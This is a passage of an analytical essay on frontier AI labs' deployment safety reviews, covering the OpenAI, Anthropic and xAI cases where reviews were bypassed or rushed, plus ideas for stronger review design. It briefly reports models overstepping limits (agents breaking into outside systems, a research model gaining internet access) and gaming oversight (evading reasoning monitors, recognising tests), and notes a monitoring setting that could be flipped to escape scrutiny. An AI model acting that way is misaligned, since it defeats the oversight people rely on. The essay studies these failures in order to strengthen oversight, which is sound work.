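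The group's written record could also omit disagreement among its members, because the framework has no rule about minority views. If three of seven members think a model's safeguards are inadequate and the chair decides in favour of deployment, the record could show only a favourable recommendation. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate. That process is better suited to reporting that a colleague broke a rule than to objecting that the group followed the rules and reached the wrong answer.

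The group also depends on whoever prepares its reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the team is gone, the reports may be weaker, and a group of busy executives is unlikely to notice a danger that a report leaves out.

When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it gave lower priority to safety drills and moved towards continuous attempts to break its safeguards. In one of its examples, testers pretend to be a misbehaving AI agent to see whether the monitoring system catches them. This would not show whether the Safety Advisory Group reads its reports closely. Testing that would require giving the group a report with a planted flaw, such as a test run on a version of the model that refused most of the questions.

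### The document written for regulators

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but commits the company to less in some places and more in others.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Deployment of a model that meets the legal definitions |
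| Staff use | Significant new agents that substantially advance capabilities | "In some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated person | Refers to the Preparedness Framework |
| Who can overrule | The board of directors | For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees risk |
| Dissent | A record of the group's decision and reasoning, with no rule on minority views | No rule |
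| What OpenAI publishes | Scope of testing, results and reasons for the decision, with redactions | Details of its assessments, in system cards or other reports |

The newer document covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, which refers to thousands of deaths. It includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But its upper tiers for biology and cyberattacks describe nearly the same capabilities as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. A model that could help a criminal kill 200 people might therefore fit the legal definition of the risk without reaching the tier at which the strongest safeguards apply.

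OpenAI also commits to writing down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable. The justification must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. This is one of the better ideas in either document, because it gives later reviewers something to check. For example, a justification might depend on the model having no access to the company's source code. If a team later gives the model that access, anyone who reads the justification will see that it no longer holds. The commitment works only if somebody compares the written conditions with what teams later do.

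The wording on external experts is weaker. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" their input, and their recommendations inform the justification "as available and appropriate", so a lab that consulted nobody could probably say it had followed this rule.

OpenAI promises to decide at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models covered by EU law. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A lab that replaced its best model every six months could therefore have a successor almost ready at each deadline and seldom update the old report, even though people might keep using the old model for years. OpenAI separately promises to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think the original justification has been materially undermined, but that would depend on somebody noticing the problem.

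### Reviews before staff use and before release

In November 2026 OpenAI described a more general procedure. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account. Each review assesses the model and the safeguards around it. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

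During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust a model in training to behave well. Once staff use the model for their own work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before allowing this use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily a monitor can follow what it is doing. OpenAI also replays records of real coding work to see how the model would have behaved. Employees who use the coding agent must generally have another system check potentially dangerous actions.

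Before public release, the model goes through more tests, including outside testing for the most capable models, and the lab reviews again the alerts that monitors raised during staff use. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. Staff use is now a formal stage with its own entry requirements, which is a clear improvement on the older framework's coverage of certain agents.

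Labs have good reason to treat staff use separately. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This probably shows both that the earlier review failed and that a cautious trial with a few employees finds problems that no test suite would. The lab is exposed to the model during such a trial, so it has to limit what the model can access.

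### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. A developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A test report might show that a model failed to escape from its isolated environment in 500 attempts. In a safety case, the developer would also have to explain why those tests resemble the conditions the model will face in use.

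In its Safeguards Report, OpenAI can argue that a model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative by claiming that the model cannot act alone for long enough, that its values or its obedience to instructions rule out such harm, that monitoring would stop it, or that it lacks the necessary access. Each claim requires different evidence.

The hard part of a safety case is combining claims about separate safeguards. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 harmful actions. Restrictions on its access stop 90% of them, and a monitor catches 90% of the remaining 100, so ten get through. But the actions that get past the restrictions may also be the hardest to detect. If the monitor catches only half of them, 50 get through. A safety case that multiplies the two failure rates therefore needs evidence that the safeguards fail for different reasons.

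In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. That would move the review to long before release. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. It thought making them as rigorous as aviation's would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

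*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discussed what still had to happen before safety cases could substantially inform decisions. A safety case can become box-ticking because the people who want to deploy the model usually write it, and because a long, well-organised argument may discourage questions. Reviewers have to look for the claim most likely to be false, and they need enough time and access to test it.

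The evidence is also getting harder to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the labs, expects monitoring a model's reasoning to lose most of its value soon, though he accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage when they cover both reasoning and actions.

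### What happens at the Critical threshold

OpenAI's strictest promise in the Preparedness Framework is to halt further development of any model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives examples of safeguards for models at the High level but does not define the Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level.

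In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. A cautious reviewer should treat "cannot rule out" as a warning. Less than two weeks later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called for a broader approach than its existing framework and promised to revise the framework. The company also said that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

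On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. It had delayed parts of development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and now judged that they sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. That judgement may have been right, but the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard that an outsider could check it against. If a lab chooses the standard after seeing the model, even a conscientious reviewer may settle on one that the model can meet. A lab can avoid suspicion of this by publishing the standard before it sees the model.

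### Evidence that the reviews take place

Published results are the easiest evidence to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on internal deployment, alignment and monitoring, and on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows a similar pattern. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. It also rated Astra High for self-improvement, the first model it had released with that rating. Mowshowitz credited the company with admitting this rather than dodging it. A lab that wanted an easy review would have reason to report lower ratings, so the high ratings are some evidence of candour. Readers cannot tell from them how hard the Safety Advisory Group pressed, or whether anyone on it objected.

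Outside testing provides a clearer example of a review that led to a change. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that got access on 26 October, 22 days before release. SecureBio tested an early variant with its separate biological filters switched off. The model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, whereas earlier models had been more likely to refuse. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in that test.

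Variants with all production safeguards refused throughout, so the weakness was in a second line of defence. It was still worth fixing because filters can fail. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings within four days, which left time to fix it. Its final report came only four days before release, and a serious problem first reported then would have been much harder to deal with.

OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine more than the finished model. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as pilot assessors, with protocols for on-site work, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors who can talk to staff might learn about an objection that never reached a report. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that many safety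 researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

### How other labs' policies compare

Labs have borrowed from one another. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three policies. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment, and they typically called for tests during training and before and after deployment. All three labs also said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which risks to track. Labs with similar policies may still review models differently, as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

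The policies that other labs published in 2025 differed most in who decided and on what basis. Anthropic gave the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and let staff report non-compliance anonymously. Microsoft gave it to the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates. Google DeepMind required a review of the safety case before it released a model that had reached one of the company's critical capability levels, and in September 2025 it extended this to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Meta promised not to release a model that posed a high risk and to stop developing one that posed a critical risk.

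xAI's policy of August 2025 relied more on numbers. One of its conditions for deployment was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Anyone with access to the model can check such a rule, which is more than one can say for "sufficiently minimised". But a model that lies 49% of the time would pass.

Labs often revise these policies, and sometimes loosen them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Reviewers have little to rely on when a launch is at stake if the company can rewrite its commitments, which is one argument for putting some of them into law.

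### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the company's use of outside assessors and its internal governance. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

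The act requires a company to follow the procedure it has described, but doesn't prescribe a passing score, an independent review committee or a right of veto. It therefore matters which document the company designates under the act. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, but the promise to halt development at the Critical threshold appears only in its Preparedness Framework, and it is unclear whether breaking that promise would violate the act. A company also has some reason to write cautious, general promises, since it can be penalised for breaking specific ones.

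Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and delaying a major release by a few weeks for a review could easily cost a large lab more than that. Under the earlier model of when avoiding review pays, a lab that thought only about money might avoid review even if it were certain to be caught, although bad publicity and lawsuits could add to the cost.

The act also protects some of the people who might object. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. An employee who only thinks that a test was badly designed, or that the Safety Advisory Group was hasty, might not meet that standard. Large developers must also provide an anonymous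 internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other labour laws may protect staff who don't have these risk responsibilities.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assess whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it in the EU, to report the assessment to the EU's AI Office, and to assign clear responsibility for overseeing and managing risk. They also agree to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against those who report concerns to the authorities.

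The code generally expects independent outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. OpenAI makes a much weaker commitment in its public document, which says it "may solicit" outside testing. That document is a summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for the EU, and OpenAI may commit to more in the full version. The company still defines what level of risk is acceptable, within the code's criteria, and its executives can overrule its reviewers.

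## When have AI labs' reviews been bypassed, rushed or made to count?

Most of what outsiders know about how these reviews work under pressure concerns OpenAI, because several of its former leaders testified under oath in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a competitor, sued it, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. For other labs, the evidence is mainly press reports and the companies' own admissions.

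### The test in India

OpenAI and its investor Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, on which Helen Toner sat from 2021 to 2023. Toner testified that the safety board's procedures became "less slapdash" over time, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without telling them. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's clearance. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 but later confirmed it.

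OpenAI's directors learned by accident that Microsoft had released a version in India without the safety board's approval. *OpenAI #16* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the New Yorker's account, in which an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, said that people more or less ignored the incident. The New Yorker relied on interviews and documents, but Toner said under oath that the directors learned of the unapproved release only afterwards.

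It is less clear who at OpenAI knew in advance. Madhyamam Online says Microsoft did not disclose the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time, but if OpenAI advised against the test, somebody there must have known Microsoft was considering it.

This is a simple case of routing around a review through a partner. Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine, so it could launch without the committee's consent. Even careful reviewers would have made no difference unless they could withhold the model or someone was prepared to enforce the agreement afterwards. Mowshowitz thinks this small trial in one country also had a lasting effect, because it put the idea of "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's early chatbot, into the training data of later models that the trial's reviewers would never see.

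The directors may also have received a false report of approval. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Altman told them in winter 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman could have misunderstood the status of the other two. A mistaken claim of approval is harder to catch than a missing approval, because directors who hear that the reviewers are satisfied have little reason to check with them.

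### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

The most serious testimony concerned a later model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when lawyers asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023.

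Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the safety board, according to techyes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026), a copy of a report by The Verge.

Toner remembered the outcome differently. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that GPT-4 Turbo came out without the safety board's review, and that Altman had told the directors it did not need one. Murati also said that Altman had called the model exempt. Both women could be right if the review came after the release, or Toner may never have heard about a review that Murati arranged.

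If Murati's account is correct, Altman tried to exempt the model from review rather than overrule the reviewers, who would never have received it and so could not have objected. One conversation with Kwon exposed the problem, but it took place only because Murati was suspicious and senior enough to act on the answer. A junior engineer who heard the same thing from the chief executive would probably have accepted it. Even a genuine legal opinion could only have addressed whether a contract required a review, not whether the model was dangerous.

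Both witnesses had some reason to be hostile. Murati now runs a rival company, Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, and Musk's lawyers offered Toner's deposition as evidence. But both risked prosecution if they lied, and Murati did not exaggerate. She described her criticism as "completely management related" and did not claim that the model was unsafe.

When asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman said, "I do not think so," according to Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that he admitted to an occasional lie and doubted that his lack of candour was the full reason the directors had dismissed him. These answers don't address what he told Murati about the legal advice.

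Miller (2026) reports that several other OpenAI witnesses disputed Musk's wider claim that the company had given up its safety commitments for profit. In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that "every other important witness" corroborated Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Eddy was comparing Altman's word with Musk's, but her statement is hard to accept as a description of the testimony about the safety board.

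After two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026). DW reports that the judge accepted this advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, while Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. No court has therefore accepted or rejected the sworn testimony about the safety board.

Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer answered that a nonprofit's directors cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion depends on facts that the two sides dispute, but his reasoning seems right. Nobody knows before a review which models are harmless, and each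 skipped review that ends well makes it easier to skip the next. In the same way, each time NASA accepted damaged O-rings before the Challenger disaster, it became easier to accept them again.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI reviewed GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024, but the review was hurried. The model was the company's first big chance to apply the testing rules in its new Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said safety team members felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. All of them spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation.

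A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the evaluations took place within one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said that a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed for several weeks and had evaluators ready in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

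The fallback plan is a better reply than it may sound, because with a tested version in reserve, OpenAI could have rejected the new one and still kept the launch date. If reviewers can stop a launch only by cancelling an event that the whole company is waiting for, they will be under great pressure to explain away a bad result. In terms of the earlier cost model, the plan reduced the loss from a refusal without taking away the power to refuse.

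But the plan could help only if a week of testing would reveal the danger. If testers have a 20% chance each week of discovering a certain dangerous ability, their chance of finding it within eight weeks is 1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 83%. A clean result after one week would be weak evidence that the ability was absent, however well the team had rehearsed.

The preparedness team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, which makes the short timetable easier to understand. But reviewers are most likely to sign without reading closely when they expect a pass, and that expectation would have been no help if it was wrong.

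Two former employees described a problem that went beyond one launch. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on controlling very capable AI, resigned days after the release and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, who had left in February, said he had noticed a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates. The preparedness team's representative recalled the conclusion as "Let's not do it again", and OpenAI committed to allowing more time in future.

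### Shorter tests and missing reports

The same complaint was made a year later, in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That may well be true of existing tests, but discovering that a new kind of test is needed takes longer, and automation did less to speed that up in 2025.

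Labs have also released models without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a launch. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report weeks later, saying the first release was experimental. Both explanations could be reasonable, but each company chose the label that excused it from reporting. An "experimental" model that anyone can use carries much the same risks to the public as a finished one.

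In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on "loss of control". *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group thinks this may have broken California's new AI safety law. OpenAI did publish a system card for GPT-6 Astra, so the dispute is probably about whether the card counts as the promised assessments. If OpenAI didn't publish an assessment, it may still have done one, but outsiders can't check.

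### How someone changed Grok's instructions

xAI, Musk's own AI company, has made the plainest admission. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. It also said that the change had circumvented its review process for prompts.

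A system prompt is ordinary text, so one person with the right access can edit it in minutes, without a training run, and change what a chatbot tells millions of people. A lab may spend months reviewing a model and still have only a light check, or none that works, on changes to its system prompt. xAI had already had a warning three months earlier, when it blamed an employee for adding, without approval, an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

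After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. The checks matter most because they would replace a rule that people are supposed to follow with a barrier in the software, much as Swedbank did after its unapproved change. Publishing the prompts gives limited protection because xAI uploads the text itself, so a secret edit to the live version would not appear in the public one, although users might notice that Grok's behaviour no longer matched it.

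The promises did not prevent further trouble. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been live for about 16 hours, but did not say that anyone had bypassed review this time. If nobody had, either the reviewers approved the update or their process did not cover it. In April 2026, when Musk presented himself in court as a champion of AI safety, Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that Grok had also produced racist posts and nonconsensual images.

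These later failures show that Grok's safeguards were weak, but not whether the repair stopped unreviewed changes, because a company can stop all such changes and still approve bad ones. Checking would require comparing every change to the live prompt with the record of approvals, and xAI controls both.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

A lab can also avoid a conflict with its own rules by changing them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

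Invented figures show when that argument works. Suppose that Anthropic's next model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and that a rival's model in its place would have a 3% chance. If Anthropic pauses, the risk is 3% multiplied by the probability that the rival fills the gap. On these assumptions, pausing alone lowers the risk only if that probability is less than a third, and raises the risk if it is more.

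The calculation is only as reliable as its estimates, though, and Anthropic would be making them about itself. A company competing for customers has an interest in believing that its rivals are more dangerous and would quickly take its place. Every lab can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. The example also leaves out any influence a pause might have on governments or other developers.

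Critics have treated the decision as evidence about Anthropic's character. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers gave the February decision as one of their reasons, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

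Nobody bypassed a review here, and openly withdrawing a promise is better than quietly breaking it. But someone at Anthropic who thinks a model is too dangerous can no longer cite a rule that requires the company to stop even if other developers don't, though they can still argue for stopping. An auditor who later checked Anthropic's conduct against its policy would also find fewer violations, because the policy would contain fewer promises.

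### Training runs and releases that OpenAI stopped

Some reviews have led to pauses in training. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training without a live internet connection and with a central system that could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

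The September pause shows that OpenAI was willing to lose 11 days at the height of a commercial race, and that it changed how it works as a result. The pause is weaker evidence about review, because the model had already got out through a gap in its isolation that a good review would have found beforehand.

Cancelling a release over a problem found before the public could use the model is closer to what a deployment review is for. Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that at the end of September OpenAI scrapped the release of a new Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. An agent that exceeds its authority might delete files or break into a system while trying to be helpful.

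It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the reviewers. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny because its agents had already broken into outside systems, and releasing another model with the same weakness would have been both dangerous and embarrassing. The review process would have faced a harder test in a period of less scrutiny. The announcement also doesn't specify whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the decision or the executives reached it themselves.

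Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that 20 House Democrats asked Altman to keep the model pause in place until independent oversight existed. By OpenAI's account, the September pause had ended four weeks before that article appeared. OpenAI had imposed the pause on itself, so it could also decide when the problem was solved.

### An outside check on Anthropic's risk report

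Anthropic has let an outsider check one of its conclusions. It gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, access to internal data on how fast the company's research was speeding up. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic issued in August and said the report understated the acceleration.

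Internal reviewers can easily miss this sort of error because they work with the company's own view of its progress, which they may have helped to form. METR could compare that view with the underlying data, and it had no product to launch. Anthropic allowed a critical finding to become public shortly before it planned to sell shares.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. It may have reached this decision independently of METR, because it said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

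Readers also have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is a more serious reason than the commercial confidentiality Meta cited for blacking out its privacy assessment, since faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous. Outside readers can't see the redacted material in either case, but METR did publish its conclusion, while the results of Meta's assessment stayed hidden.

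### Why the public cases are a biased sample

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company and threatened their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they did. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, recounts that Hilton signed one to keep his equity, and that it also forbade him to reveal its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his equity rather than sign. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it.

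Hilton is the researcher who later described how OpenAI ignored the breach in India. If he and others had kept to the agreement, that part of the story might never have become public. There may be similar incidents that nobody has described, and an outsider cannot estimate how many.

Fear of losing one's job can have the same effect. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI defended its decision. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the episode shows the danger of leaving labs to oversee themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so one would expect him to take their side.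 But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, colleagues who don't know the details may decide it is safer not to raise concerns.

The lawsuit distorts the sample in another way. OpenAI had a wealthy opponent whose lawyers could demand documents and question former executives, and no other lab has faced a comparable trial about its safety reviews. Suppose two labs each bypass a review ten times, and each incident has a 30% chance of becoming public at the first lab and a 3% chance at the second. We would expect to hear about three incidents at the first lab, and there is a 74% chance we would hear about none at the second. Counting known incidents would make the second lab look far better, although both bypassed reviews equally often.

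Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, and concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had observed OpenAI unusually closely, but it was only one company, and they had just lost a struggle for control of it. Their experience is good evidence that self-governance can fail this way, but much weaker evidence about what happens at other companies.

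Successful reviews also go unreported. A lab gains from announcing a pause that makes it look responsible, but it has less reason to publicise a project that an engineer dropped after a reviewer asked a difficult question. If engineers often drop projects this way, the public record makes reviews look less effective than they are. Journalists add to the imbalance because they have little reason to report the routine approval of a safe model.

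Even internal records can leave out the disagreement an investigator would most want to find. Mowshowitz quotes the New Yorker's account of a vote by OpenAI's directors on the company's change to a capped-profit structure. Holden Karnofsky voted against it, according to notes from the time. After a lawyer warned that his dissent might lead to an investigation, the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says that several employees remember him abstaining.

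## Which design features would keep a lab's deployment review substantive?

Several of the labs' known failures happened before review began. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without clearance, someone at xAI edited Grok's instructions without following the company's review process, and according to Mira Murati, Sam Altman wrongly told her that a new model was exempt from review. A lab therefore has to make sure that models and changes reach its reviewers, as well as that the reviewers examine them properly.

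### Getting the work in front of a reviewer

A lab can close many of these routes by using one definition of deployment everywhere. Buhl and colleagues define it as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, which covers a partner's trial and use by the lab's own programmers as well as public release. The lab would also need to count changes to a model already in use, such as further training, a new system prompt or permission to use another tool. The evidence for this consists of individual cases, but it is fairly strong because reviewers cannot find problems in work they never see. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that risks now emerge during development itself, which is another reason to include staff use. The drawback is that a lab may edit its prompts many times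 a week, and a committee that had to read every edit would soon stop reading them carefully.

Setting the depth of review by risk keeps the workload manageable. Suppose reviewers have 200 hours a month for 100 items, or two hours each. If 90 of the items are routine and need only 15 minutes after automatic tests, the reviewers have nearly 18 hours for each of the other ten. DORA recommends this kind of sorting for software, though nobody seems to have tested it in a trial. Teams may understate their risks, so the lab should sort by facts that software can check, such as whether an agent gains a new permission. It should also give a few randomly chosen routine items a full review. DORA also suggests measuring, for each level of risk, how many changes need manual approval and how long they wait for it. The sorting isn't working if trivial and dangerous updates wait equally long.

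A release system that cannot proceed without a recorded approval prevents people from ignoring a rule about what needs review. The lab's servers would run a model only if they found an approval for that exact combination of weights, prompt, tools and users. A fault in the system that stores the approvals would also stop the launch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a similar system that the company has built for emergencies. It can halt any model running on the company's research computers, and it also stops the models' output if Control Room itself goes down.

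Swedbank and xAI both turned to software barriers after unapproved changes, which suggests that such barriers are practical but doesn't show how well they work. Barriers can also have gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's internal monitoring by the evaluation group METR. METR found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify AI agents' activity, which greatly reduced the chance that anyone would monitor that activity. A lab that relies on a release lock should therefore pay somebody to try to launch a model without approval.

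A lock that blocks unapproved deployments is most awkward in an emergency. If a released model starts helping people attack hospitals, staff must be able to switch it off without approval, so the system should require approval only for changes that add a model, a user or a power. Releasing a repaired version is harder because it counts as a new model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would let an auditor clear one named version early to deal with one specific incident. A higher body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

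Some exemptions from review will be reasonable, but the person who wants an exemption should not decide whether it applies. A manager would submit facts, such as how the new version's test scores differ from the old one's, and a reviewer on duty would answer within a day. At 20 minutes each, 50 requests a month would take reviewers about 17 hours. A list of every exemption would let an auditor notice that one team had received 30. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Murati exposed a doubtful exemption by asking a second person. But the University of Pittsburgh exempted Gerald Schatten's stem-cell work from full review based on information he had supplied, so a separate decision-maker helps only if she can check the facts. annawang adds a penalty for a developer that wrongly says its model is not covered.

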